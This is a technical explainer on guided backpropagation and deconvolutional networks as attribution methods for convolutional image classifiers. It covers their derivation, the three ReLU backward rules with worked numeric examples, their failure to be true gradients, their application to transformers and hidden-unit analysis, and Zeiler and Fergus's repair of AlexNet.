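# Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks as explanations of hidden neurons and output decisions

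## What are these methods meant to show?

Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, are two procedures for explaining image-recognition networks. After a trained network has processed a photograph, an analyst picks one of the numbers it computed on the way to its answer, and the procedure carries a signal from that number back through the layers to the pixels. The result is a picture the same size as the photograph, in which the pixels that stand out are supposedly the ones the chosen number depended on. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) first used the deconvnet this way, and *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) derived guided backpropagation from it.

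### One photograph on its way through a network

The network that Zeiler and Fergus examined is a useful example because it is small by later standards and has all the usual parts. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Its output is a probability for each of 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection at the time.

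The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 147 of them, covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats this until it has covered the image. This operation is a convolution, and the resulting grid of sums is a feature map, or channel. The layer produces one feature map for each filter. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large sums where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so its feature map shows where the image has edges of that kind.

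Each single number in a feature map is a unit, or neuron. The units of one feature map all use the same weights and differ only in the patch of the image that they cover. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, give the general formula for a unit inside a network:

$$h_j = F\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij} x_i\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $F$ is a nonlinear function. In the networks considered here, $F$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(x, 0)$, which keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero. A unit therefore outputs exactly zero when its patch matches its filter badly, and a slight change to the patch will usually leave the output at zero.

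The network then applies max pooling, which divides each feature map into overlapping regions of 3 by 3 units and keeps only the largest value in each. After this step and another that evens out contrast between the maps, 96 maps of 55 by 55 units remain, or 290,400 numbers. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains that pooling makes the later layers less sensitive to small shifts of the object. But the later layers no longer receive the exact position of each maximum, so any procedure that works backwards through the network has to get it from another source.

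Four more convolutional layers follow, with filters that act on the feature maps below them instead of on pixels. A unit higher up depends on a larger part of the photograph, which researchers call its receptive field. At the top of this stack the photograph has become 256 maps of 6 by 6 units. Fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from all the values beneath it, turn these 9,216 numbers into one score per class. That score is the logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

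$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The logits are the output units of the network. Everything between them and the pixels is a hidden unit.

### What a gradient with respect to the pixels measures

Suppose the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the list of the photograph's 150,528 pixel values. If pixel value $x_i$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the score rises by $w_i\varepsilon$. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels lists the rate of change for every pixel value, so in this linear case it is the weight vector $w$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this example and interprets the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel for the class.

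Even when the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, a pixel's gradient can differ from its contribution. The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how the score would change if the pixel changed, while the contribution is $w_i x_i$. A pixel with a large weight and a value of zero therefore has a large gradient but adds nothing to the score. People who look at a gradient picture often want to know about contribution.

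A real network is far from linear. Near one particular photograph $I_0$, however, a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is now specific to this photograph. If the network consists only of filters, ReLUs and max pooling, the approximation is exact for changes to the photograph so small that no ReLU input changes sign and the maximum in each pooling region stays at the same position.

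Backpropagation computes $w$. It starts with a 1 at the chosen unit and works down one layer at a time, multiplying at each step by the local rate of change, as the chain rule prescribes. Suppose a toy network has two pixels, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ and $h_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$, and a score $S = 2h_1 + 5h_2$. The forward pass gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0$ and $S = 4$. In the backward pass, the 1 at the score becomes 2 at $h_1$ and 5 at $h_2$. The ReLU at $h_2$ blocks the 5 because its input was negative, so a tiny change in the pixels would leave $h_2$ at zero. The 2 passes through the ReLU at $h_1$ and becomes $+2$ at $x_1$ and $-2$ at $x_2$, which means that brightening $x_1$ raises the score and brightening $x_2$ lowers it. If the two pixels swap values, $h_2$ becomes the active unit and the gradient changes to $-5$ and $+5$, so the same weights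 give a different explanation.

Similarly, max pooling sends the signal back only to the position that held the maximum. Dumoulin and Visin write the convolution as a matrix $C$. With a 3 by 3 filter on an image of 4 by 4 pixels, $C$ turns 16 numbers into 4. The backward pass uses the same weights and multiplies by the transposed matrix $C^T$, which turns 4 numbers into 16. One forward pass and one backward pass give the rate of change for every pixel at once, so the calculation takes little computation. Training uses the same algorithm to compute how the error depends on the weights, in order to adjust them. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variables.

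An attribution map is an image that gives each pixel a value for its contribution to the chosen unit's response. Simonyan and colleagues made one from the gradient by taking the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and called it a saliency map. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation also produce attribution maps, but they don't follow the chain rule at the ReLUs, so their values are not true derivatives of the unit's response.

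### A hidden unit or a class score

The backward pass can begin at any unit, and the arithmetic is the same in each case. The resulting map is meant to show what in the image made a hidden unit fire if the pass begins at that unit, or what raised the score of a class if it begins at that class's logit. The *Algorithm Descriptions* of Captum, a software library of explanation methods, reserve the term "primary attribution" for the contribution of input features to a model's output and list neuron attribution as a separate group. In one of Captum's code examples, a layer has 12 feature maps of 32 by 32 units, and the user selects a single unit with the index (4, 1, 2), which gives its feature map, row and column.

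A hidden neuron and the output decision can depend on different parts of the same photograph. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across several test images and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly. In a photograph of a car, the feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another, the feature map responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this difference to the classifier using many feature maps at once. A faithful picture of one hidden unit, even the most active in its layer, therefore does not by itself explain the decision.

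A logit also corresponds to a known class, unlike a hidden unit. Simonyan and colleagues point out that they knew which output unit represented each class because the network was trained with labels, whereas earlier researchers who trained without labels needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit for a given class. Someone looking at the map of the "dog" logit already knows it is supposed to be about dogs. With a hidden unit, the viewer has to work out from the picture both what pattern the unit responded to and where that pattern is.

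To explain a class decision, one can start from the logit or the probability of that class. The probability also rises when the scores of rival classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when they searched for images that maximise a class score, so that the search would concentrate on the class in question.

That search is easy to confuse with attribution, because it uses the same gradient. It has no photograph to explain. The algorithm starts from a blank image and changes the pixels step by step, so as to solve

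$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. The result is a synthetic image that depicts what the network has learned about the class in general. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives this family of methods its usual name and treats attribution as the other main thread of research on interpreting networks. The vocabulary was looser before that: Zeiler and Fergus called their deconvnet pictures "feature visualizations", although each of them belongs to one photograph. They preferred their own approach to synthesis, which in their view needs a careful starting point and reveals nothing about how much a pattern can vary before the unit stops responding.

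### From learning features to explaining them

The deconvolutional network began as something else. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, had no classifier to explain. They wanted to learn useful features from images without labels, and they modelled each colour channel $y_c$ of an image as a sum of feature maps $z_k$ convolved with filters $f_{k,c}$:

$$\sum_k z_k * f_{k,c} = y_c$$

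An ordinary convolutional network computes feature maps from an image. A deconvolutional network models the image as built from feature maps, and it gets its name because recovering those maps means undoing a convolution. Many different sets of maps could fit the same image, so the method adds a penalty that favours maps consisting mostly of zeros and finds the solution by iterative optimisation. Trained on small collections of fruit and city scenes, the network learned filters for corners, junctions and parallel lines.

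A year later Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling. Rebuilding an image through a pooling layer requires the position of each maximum, so they recorded these positions in variables called switches. The four-layer model still learned without labels, from 3,060 images, but it could now project a single activation in the top layer down to the pixels. For a photograph of a woman, one activation yielded her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and another yielded mostly her hair.

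In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus kept this downward projection but dropped the learning. They attached the deconvnet to a classifier they had already trained, reused the classifier's filters in transposed form, and replaced the optimisation with a single pass down through the layers. They used this method to visualise hidden feature maps, and made the strong claim that it showed the input pattern that "originally caused a given activation".

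Simonyan and colleagues started from the class scores the same year. They compared the gradient of these scores with the deconvnet layer by layer and found the two equivalent except at the ReLUs. The deconvnet had grown out of image reconstruction, but it was closely related to ordinary backpropagation, so it could also be started from a class score.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation while studying whether a good classifier needs max pooling. They built a classifier without pooling, which therefore had no switches, and the deconvnet failed to give sharp, recognisable pictures for its higher layers. So they combined the deconvnet's treatment of ReLUs with that of the plain gradient, and applied the new method to intermediate layers and to the class scores just before the softmax. The resulting pictures were strikingly sharp with or without switches. This sharpness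 was also most of the evidence for the method. It was compared with the older methods only by placing pictures side by side, and nobody had yet tested systematically whether a picture would change along with the unit it was supposed to explain.

### The other deconvolution network

"Deconvolution" also names a type of network layer, which is different from the explanation method. *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?* (2016) traces the term "deconvolution layer" to Zeiler's papers, from which Caffe, a widely used software package, adopted it. The layer spreads each input value over a patch of outputs, using the transposed matrix described above. Dumoulin and Visin prefer the term "transposed convolution", with some reason, because the layer restores the shape of the original input but generally not its values.

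Engineers can use that layer in networks that produce images. *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation* (Noh, Hong and Han, 2015) uses it to label every pixel of a photograph with the class of object it belongs to. The network takes the convolutional part of an existing classifier and adds a mirror image of it on top, with unpooling layers that use switches, transposed convolutions and ReLUs. On a diagram it looks much like the 2013 deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus, but the mirrored half has its own filters, trained on images with hand-labelled object outlines, and outputs a new prediction about the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet takes all its filters from the classifier under study, with no training of its own, and makes no predictions.

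## How does the signal travel back from a unit to the pixels?

The backward pass can start only after the photograph has gone forward through the network, because some layers need a record of the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, call this record the bottleneck information, since it is much smaller than the data the layers processed. It consists of the switches from the max-pooling layers and the forward masks, which record whether each ReLU's input was positive.

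Zeiler and Fergus set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one under study. They then unpool, rectify and filter, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels. Their starting signal is the unit's own activation, whereas the plain gradient starts with a 1. This difference affects only the brightness of the picture, because in all the methods discussed here, doubling the starting signal doubles every later signal.

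### Filters and pooling

In a convolutional layer, the signal at a unit passes back to each of the unit's inputs, multiplied by the weight connecting that input to the unit. Most inputs feed several units, so each receives the sum of the signals from those units.

Suppose a filter with the weights 1, 2 and 3 slides along a row of five pixels and produces a sum at each of three positions. The middle pixel is multiplied by 3 in the first position, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. If the signals $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ arrive at the three sums, the middle pixel receives $3R_1 + 2R_2 + 1R_3$, so the backward pass uses the same filter in reverse order. In two dimensions, this means flipping the filter vertically and horizontally. The backward pass ignores the bias because it does not depend on the pixels. Fully connected layers work the same way, with the transposed weight matrix in place of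 the flipped filter.

At a max-pooling layer, the switches direct the signal back to the position of each maximum. When pooling regions overlap, as they do in Zeiler and Fergus's network, one unit can be the maximum of several regions, and it then receives the sum of their signals.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet and the derivative agree in both of these operations. Let $X_n$ be the input of layer $n$, $K_n$ its filter, $\widehat{K}_n$ the flipped filter and $f$ the activity of the chosen unit. If the forward pass computes $X_{n+1} = X_n \star K_n$, where $\star$ stands for convolution, then the chain rule gives

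$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \widehat{K}_n$$

The deconvnet computes its reconstruction as $R_n = R_{n+1} \star \widehat{K}_n$, which is the same operation the gradient uses to pass back through a convolution. For max pooling, the derivative is 1 at the position of the maximum and 0 elsewhere, because a tiny change in any smaller value does not change the maximum. A switch records this same position. The ReLU is therefore the only one of the three operations where the deconvnet and the plain gradient can differ.

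This comparison leaves out the contrast layers in Zeiler and Fergus's network. The deconvnet passes the signal through these layers unchanged, while the plain gradient uses their derivative. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both versions and found little difference in the pictures.

### Three rules at the ReLU

Let $y$ be the input that a ReLU received in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The three methods pass on the following signals:

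$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{plain gradient:} \quad & R \cdot [y > 0] \\
\text{deconvnet:} \quad & R \cdot [R > 0] \\
\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad & R \cdot [y > 0] \cdot [R > 0]
\end{aligned}
$$

The plain gradient applies the forward mask, so it blocks the signal at every unit that was inactive for this photograph. The deconvnet replaces the mask with a ReLU on the backward signal, which removes negative values wherever they occur. Guided backpropagation applies both the mask and the ReLU.

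Zeiler and Fergus justified the backward ReLU by analogy with the forward pass. A feature map has no negative values after a ReLU, so they argued that a valid reconstruction of it should have none either. This makes sense if the signal is an estimate of the feature map, but not if it is a rate of change, which can validly be negative. A unit with an activation of 5 can have a rate of $-2$, which means that the class score falls when the unit responds more strongly.

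Springenberg and colleagues gave a different reason for the same step. They wanted to exclude negative signals from the picture because these belong to units that decrease the activity of the unit under study. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, add that the two conditions use different information. Whether $y$ is positive depends on the photograph and the lower layers, while the sign of $R$ comes from the higher layers and indicates whether more activity in this unit would increase or decrease the chosen unit's activity.

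In Captum, one flag switches between deconvolution and guided backpropagation by selecting which signal to rectify at each ReLU. Deconvolution applies $\max(\cdot, 0)$ to the signal from above, $R$, while guided backpropagation applies it to the signal that the chain rule would pass on, $R \cdot [y > 0]$.

Both methods suppress negative gradients, but only guided backpropagation also applies the usual forward mask. In the deconvnet, positive signals pass even where the activation was negative, as DEEL's *Deconvnet*, a documentation page for the explanation library Xplique, correctly states. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, wrongly describes both methods as applying the mask.

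### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two pixels, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and three ReLU units with the weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their inputs are 2, 1 and $-1$, so $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 = 0$. The output is

$$A = h_1 - h_2 + h_3 = 1$$

The backward pass starts with a 1 at $A$, which becomes $1$, $-1$ and $1$ at the three hidden units. The plain gradient blocks the signal at $h_3$ because that unit was inactive. The deconvnet blocks it at $h_2$ because the signal there is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it at both. The remaining signal returns to the pixels through the weights. For the deconvnet, for example, $x_1$ receives $+1$ from $h_1$ and $-1$ from $h_3$, which cancel, and $x_2$ receives $+1$ from $h_3$.

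If the output is instead $B = h_1 - 3h_2 + h_3 = -1$, the second pixel lowers the output three times as much.

| Method | Signal at $h_1, h_2, h_3$ after the ReLU step, for $A$ | Map for $A$ | Map for $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $(1, -1, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -3)$ |
| Deconvnet | $(1, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |

The plain gradient is correct in both cases, because near this input $A$ equals $x_1 - x_2$ and $B$ equals $x_1 - 3x_2$. The deconvnet highlights only $x_2$, although brightening $x_2$ lowers the output. This happens because of $h_3$, a unit that did not respond to this input. Guided backpropagation highlights $x_1$, which does raise the output, but it leaves $x_2$ blank even though the output also depends on $x_2$.

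Neither map changes between $A$ and $B$, although the output changes from 1 to $-1$. Both maps stay the same for every output of the form $h_1 - c\,h_2 + h_3$ with $c \geq 0$. At $c = 100$ the output is $-98$, and the guided backpropagation map still shows only a bright first pixel.

Another check is to multiply each map by the pixel values and add up the products. For the plain gradient, this gives $2 - 1 = 1$ for $A$ and $2 - 3 = -1$ for $B$. These sums equal the outputs because the network has no biases. Guided backpropagation gives 2 for both inputs, and the deconvnet gives 1 for both, which matches the output for $A$ by coincidence. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) describes making the contributions add up to the score as a design goal of methods that propagate relevance backwards, which guided backpropagation doesn't achieve.

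The backward ReLU thus discards negative evidence. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods as using the ReLU to counteract negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) groups guided backpropagation with several other explanation methods under one "Negative Filtering Rule".

Both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard some evidence that favours the class. Suppose a unit $h = \max(2 - x, 0)$ responds to darkness at a pixel $x$, and the score is $S = -h$. At $x = 1$, brightening the pixel reduces $h$ and raises the score, so the gradient is $+1$. But the signal at $h$ is $-1$, and both methods set it to zero there, so they assign the pixel zero. In a real classifier, a pixel can support "dog" by reducing the activation of a unit that counts against "dog", and neither method can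 show support that reaches the score only in this way.

The finished maps can still contain negative values because the last operation before the pixels applies a filter, and filters have negative weights. A unit that responds to a bright area beside a dark one gets a map with positive values on one side and negative values on the other, even if every signal at the ReLUs was positive. These negative values describe the pattern that activates the unit, so they don't restore the signals from units that lowered the output.

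### Why the results are not gradients

For a given photograph, the chain rule's backward pass is linear in the starting signal, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out. This holds even though a ReLU is not linear in its input, because the forward pass has already fixed the mask. The gradient of a sum is therefore the sum of the gradients, and reversing the sign of an output reverses the sign of its gradient.

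A backward ReLU breaks this rule. In the small network, the gradient of $h_2$ is $(0, 1)$ and the gradient of $-h_2$ is $(0, -1)$. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation also give $(0, 1)$ for $h_2$, but they give $(0, 0)$ for $-h_2$. If a function rises with $x_2$, its negative must fall with $x_2$, so these maps cannot both be derivatives of the outputs they are supposed to explain. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this by calling the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

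The guided backpropagation map for $A$ is the gradient of a different function, $h_1 + h_3$, which is $A$ without its negative term. In a deeper network, the method makes such deletions at every ReLU layer, and which units it deletes depends on both the photograph and the chosen unit. Guided backpropagation therefore does not compute the gradients of any single simplified network.

### What happens without max pooling

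The deconvnet uses no forward masks, so the photograph can influence the shape of the deconvnet's picture only through the max-pooling switches. If a network has no max pooling, the deconvnet's picture of a given unit must therefore be the same for every photograph, except in brightness.

The network that Springenberg and colleagues built without pooling shows the practical effect. It has twelve convolutional layers, some of which move their filters by more than one position at a time and so shrink the feature maps as pooling would. On ImageNet it was nearly as accurate as the well-known 2012 network on which Zeiler and Fergus had modelled theirs, misclassifying 41.2% of the validation images against 40.7%, with about a sixth of the parameters.

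Without switches, the deconvnet's pictures don't depend on a photograph. This was an advantage in the first three layers, where the deconvnet could show one pattern for each filter. The pictures revealed that the striped edge detectors usually found in the first layer of such networks appeared only in the third. Springenberg and colleagues explain the deconvnet's failure in higher layers by invariance: a unit there responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so no single pattern can represent it. A sensible picture has to show what the unit responded to in a particular photograph. The deconvnet can't show this without switches, but guided backpropagation can, because its forward masks depend on the photograph.

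To compare the methods with and without switches, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the larger filter steps in the trained network with 2-by-2 max pooling. They then visualized the strongest activation in the last convolutional layer and in the layer just before the softmax. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

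The test was somewhat unfair to the deconvnet because the network had been trained without the pooling layers it now contained. Springenberg and colleagues noted this and added a control with CaffeNet, a standard network trained with max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. The deconvnet's failure without switches follows from its rule and would occur in any network of this kind. Only the side-by-side pictures support the claim that guided backpropagation is better even with switches.

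### Which step makes the picture sharp

Guided backpropagation adds the backward ReLU to the plain gradient, or the forward mask to the deconvnet. Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the effects of these steps by building every combination. At the ReLUs, the signal could pass through the forward mask, the backward ReLU, both or neither. At the pooling layers, it could follow the switches or go to the centre of each region. This gives eight "reversed architectures", three of which correspond to known methods. SaliNet is the plain gradient and the only one of the eight that computes a derivative, DeConvNet is the deconvnet, and DeSaliNet has the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation.

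Mahendran and Vedaldi applied all eight versions to a photograph of a trilobite, starting each time from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. The backward ReLU made the largest difference. Only the four versions with it recovered the edges of the object. The plain gradient gave only a fuzzy patch in roughly the right place. Adding the forward mask to the backward ReLU made the picture considerably sharper. The switches contributed least. Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule without switches gave an arguably crisper picture than the deconvnet with switches.

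Each positive signal that reaches a filter adds a copy of the filter's pattern to the picture, and each negative signal adds the same pattern with light and dark reversed. Removing the negative signals brings out edges because overlapping copies of opposite sign would otherwise cancel. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain the effect by polarity. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and the backward ReLU makes the returning signal non-negative too.

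The switches contain more information about the photograph than the forward masks do, even though they matter less for the sharpness of the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found this in a second experiment, in which they trained separate networks to reconstruct the photograph from the classifier's output together with parts of the bottleneck information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone. Using both made the error 15% lower than with the switches alone.

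Mahendran and Vedaldi's deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus had published. They suspected this was because Zeiler and Fergus had used a modified version of the 2012 network, but they could not obtain a copy to check. Some of the deconvnet's original appeal may therefore have depended on that particular network. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that the maps hardly changed when they chose a different unit, so even a sharp picture may not be specific to the chosen unit.

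### Skip connections, smooth activations and transformers

The ReLU rules also apply to later convolutional networks that use ReLUs. Many of these, such as ResNet, have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block computes $x + F(x)$. In the backward pass, one copy of the signal travels through $F$ and another goes straight to $x$, where the two are added. Skip connections need no new rule, but the copy on the shortcut bypasses the ReLUs inside the block and so passes through fewer steps that remove negative values.

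Grün and colleagues ran guided backpropagation on four networks, ranging from the 2012 design, with an error rate of 41.8%, to ResNet-101, with 23.4%. In their pictures, the more accurate networks depended on more sharply focused features. They showed only two photographs, a wombat and a space shuttle, so this is at most a hint about the networks. The experiment also confirms that the method runs on a network with skip connections.

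Smooth activation functions are harder to accommodate. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, typically use the function GELU. SiLU, also known as Swish, is another common choice. *DAVE* (2026), which presents an explanation method for vision transformers, writes both in the form

$$f(y) = y\,\phi(y)$$

where $\phi$ is a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For GELU it is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and for SiLU it is the sigmoid function. A ReLU has the same form with a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 at $y = 0$. With a smooth gate, no unit is ever simply on or off, so there is no forward mask to record.

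The reason for the backward ReLU also disappears. GELU outputs about $-0.16$ at $y = -1$, so its feature maps contain negative values and a reconstruction of them may too. Its slope there is about $-0.08$, which makes it unclear whether guided backpropagation should remove negative signals before or after multiplying by the slope. The order doesn't matter for a ReLU, because its slope is either 0 or 1. For GELU at $y = -1$, a signal of $-1$ would be removed under the first option, but under the second it would become $+0.08$ and pass.

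The Captum library changes the backward pass only at a network's ReLU modules. Other activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, pass on the ordinary gradient. A user who requests guided backpropagation for a vision transformer whose activation functions are all GELUs therefore gets the ordinary gradient, labelled as guided backpropagation. Captum raises no error, and it displays its usual message about setting hooks on ReLU activations whether or not it finds any.

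The same can happen with an ordinary ReLU network. Captum runs on PyTorch, which lets programmers write a ReLU as either a module or a function call, but Captum can modify only the modules. Its documentation includes a warning about this, and its FAQ repeats that some methods require activations in module form. Because of this restriction, anyone interpreting a published "guided backpropagation" map of a network with other activations needs to check the code first.

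Transformers add a further difficulty because attention does not involve a ReLU. An attention layer computes a weighted average of values from different patches, and the weights also depend on the image. The chain rule sends the signal back through both the values and the weights, but recent methods often omit one of these routes. *HiLRP* (2026) treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so the signal travels only through the values. It passes relevance through GELU and the normalisation layers unchanged.

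Stefani and colleagues describe a similar solution for Mamba, a newer type of network in which one signal multiplies another. If both factors received full credit for the result, the total credit would double at every multiplication. MambaLRP therefore treats one factor, the gate, as a constant and gives all the credit to the other. Stefani and colleagues include the guided backpropagation rule in their overview of the field but don't use it in their experiments on the three kinds of network they compare.

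Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, generalize the fixed gate into a rule they call the pullback. It treats every gate, switch and attention weight as a constant and transposes the remaining linear operation. For ReLUs and max pooling, this gives exactly the plain gradient. For GELU, the pullback and the gradient can differ even in sign. At $y = -1$, the pullback multiplies the signal by the gate, about $0.16$, while the gradient multiplies it by the slope, about $-0.08$.

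Satkiewicz and colleagues aim to improve on the gradient in ReLU networks by replacing the hard forward mask with a smooth one in the backward pass only. Their method is another form of modified backpropagation, but it lets negative signals through. In the small network above, it would still show that $x_2$ counts against the output, and more heavily for $B$ than for $A$.

ViTLRP, a newer method that Stefani and colleagues use for vision transformers, still discards negative evidence. For each attention weight, it multiplies the gradient of the class score by a relevance value and sets negative products to zero. This is the same $\max(\cdot, 0)$ operation, applied at the attention weights instead of the ReLUs.

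## How are they used to explain a hidden neuron?

To explain a hidden neuron, an analyst first specifies it by layer, feature map and position in the map. The analyst then runs a photograph forward through the network, sets every other activation in the layer to zero, and propagates the remaining value back to the pixels using one of the ReLU rules described above.

Most of the picture usually stays blank, because a hidden unit depends only on the pixels in its receptive field. The analyst therefore crops the picture to that field and shows the same patch of the photograph beside it. The size of the field follows from the filters. If layer $n$ has filters $k_n$ positions wide that move in steps (strides) of $s_n$, then

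$$r_n = r_{n-1} + (k_n - 1)\,j_{n-1}, \qquad j_n = j_{n-1}\,s_n$$

Here $r_n$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels and $j_n$ is the distance between the fields of neighbouring units, with $r_0 = j_0 = 1$ for the pixels. In Springenberg and colleagues' network without pooling, the first layer has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so $r_1 = 11$ and $j_1 = 4$. The field grows to 67 pixels in the sixth layer, 131 in the ninth and 195 in the last. A picture of a sixth-layer unit thus covers about 9% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and a picture of a last-layer unit covers up to 76%.

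### Finding photographs that excite the unit

If the chosen unit is inactive for a photograph, the deconvnet has no activation to project and its output image is blank. ReLU units are often inactive, so the analyst first has to find photographs that excite the unit. To do this, the analyst runs a large collection of images through the network, records the largest value in the feature map and its position for each image, and keeps the images with the highest values. All units in a feature map share the same weights, so the strongest responses come from the same filter even when their positions differ.

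This search is informative even before any backward pass. If the nine strongest patches all contain printed text, the feature map probably has something to do with text. *Deep learning for computational biology*, a 2016 review, notes that retrieving such images "yields no explicit representation" of the feature but does give an overview of what distinguishes them from other images.

However, the patches can have more than one thing in common. If they all show a dog on a lawn, the search doesn't reveal whether the feature map responds to the dog or the lawn. The backward pass is supposed to settle this by marking the relevant pixels within each patch. Zeiler and Fergus said this was how their pictures differed from earlier work that showed only the patches.

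The backward pass can't show what a unit responds to in photographs that the search leaves out. The nine strongest activations from a set of 50,000 photographs show only the top of a unit's range, and the unit may respond to something else at moderate strength. The set may also lack the pattern that would excite the unit most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) calls the restriction to existing images needless and synthesises an input by gradient ascent instead. A simpler addition is to show contrasting examples. One format in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) pairs each high-activating image with a low-activating one, and the task is to name the property that separates the two groups.

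### What the pictures showed in layers 2 to 5

Zeiler and Fergus searched the ImageNet validation set for the nine strongest activations of each feature map and projected each one separately. They published the results for a random selection of maps in layers 2 to 5. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 was more specific to classes, with maps that responded to dog faces and birds' legs, for example. Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

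Zeiler and Fergus showed nine activations instead of one because the differences between them indicate which changes in the input have little effect on the feature map's response. If nine dogs in nine poses all excite the same map, its response does not depend much on pose. For most maps, the nine projections resembled one another more than the nine patches did. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the projections containing only the structure that excites the map.

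Zeiler and Fergus's best example is a map in layer 5 whose patches seem to have little in common. The objects in the foreground differ, but the projections all highlight the grass behind them. A viewer with only the patches would probably have looked for a similarity among the objects, so a backward pass can suggest a hypothesis that the patches alone would not. Zeiler and Fergus did not report testing this hypothesis, for example by covering the grass and measuring whether the map's activity fell.

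They also followed individual feature maps through training, projecting the strongest activation at eight points between the first and the 64th pass through the training images. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. Some pictures changed abruptly between two points because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation. Such a jump may look like a sudden change in what the map has learned, even if the weights changed only a little.

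### Repairing an existing network

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to find faults in AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer contained aliasing artefacts, false patterns that arise when a network samples an image too sparsely.

AlexNet's first layer used filters of 11 by 11 pixels with a stride of 4. If a filter responds to stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a stride of 4 samples each stripe at a slightly different point, and the feature map contains a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels. The next layer can't distinguish this from a coarse pattern that is really in the image. At a stride of 2, the samples are close enough to preserve the 5-pixel repetition.

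Zeiler and Fergus changed the first layer to filters of 7 by 7 pixels with a stride of 2. The artefacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead". Their copy of AlexNet had misclassified 40.5% of the validation images, and for 18.1% the correct class was not among its top five guesses. The modified network reduced these error rates to 38.4% and 16.5%. Five modified networks combined with a larger variant reached a top-five error of 14.8% on the test set, which Zeiler and Fergus reported as the best published result at the time.

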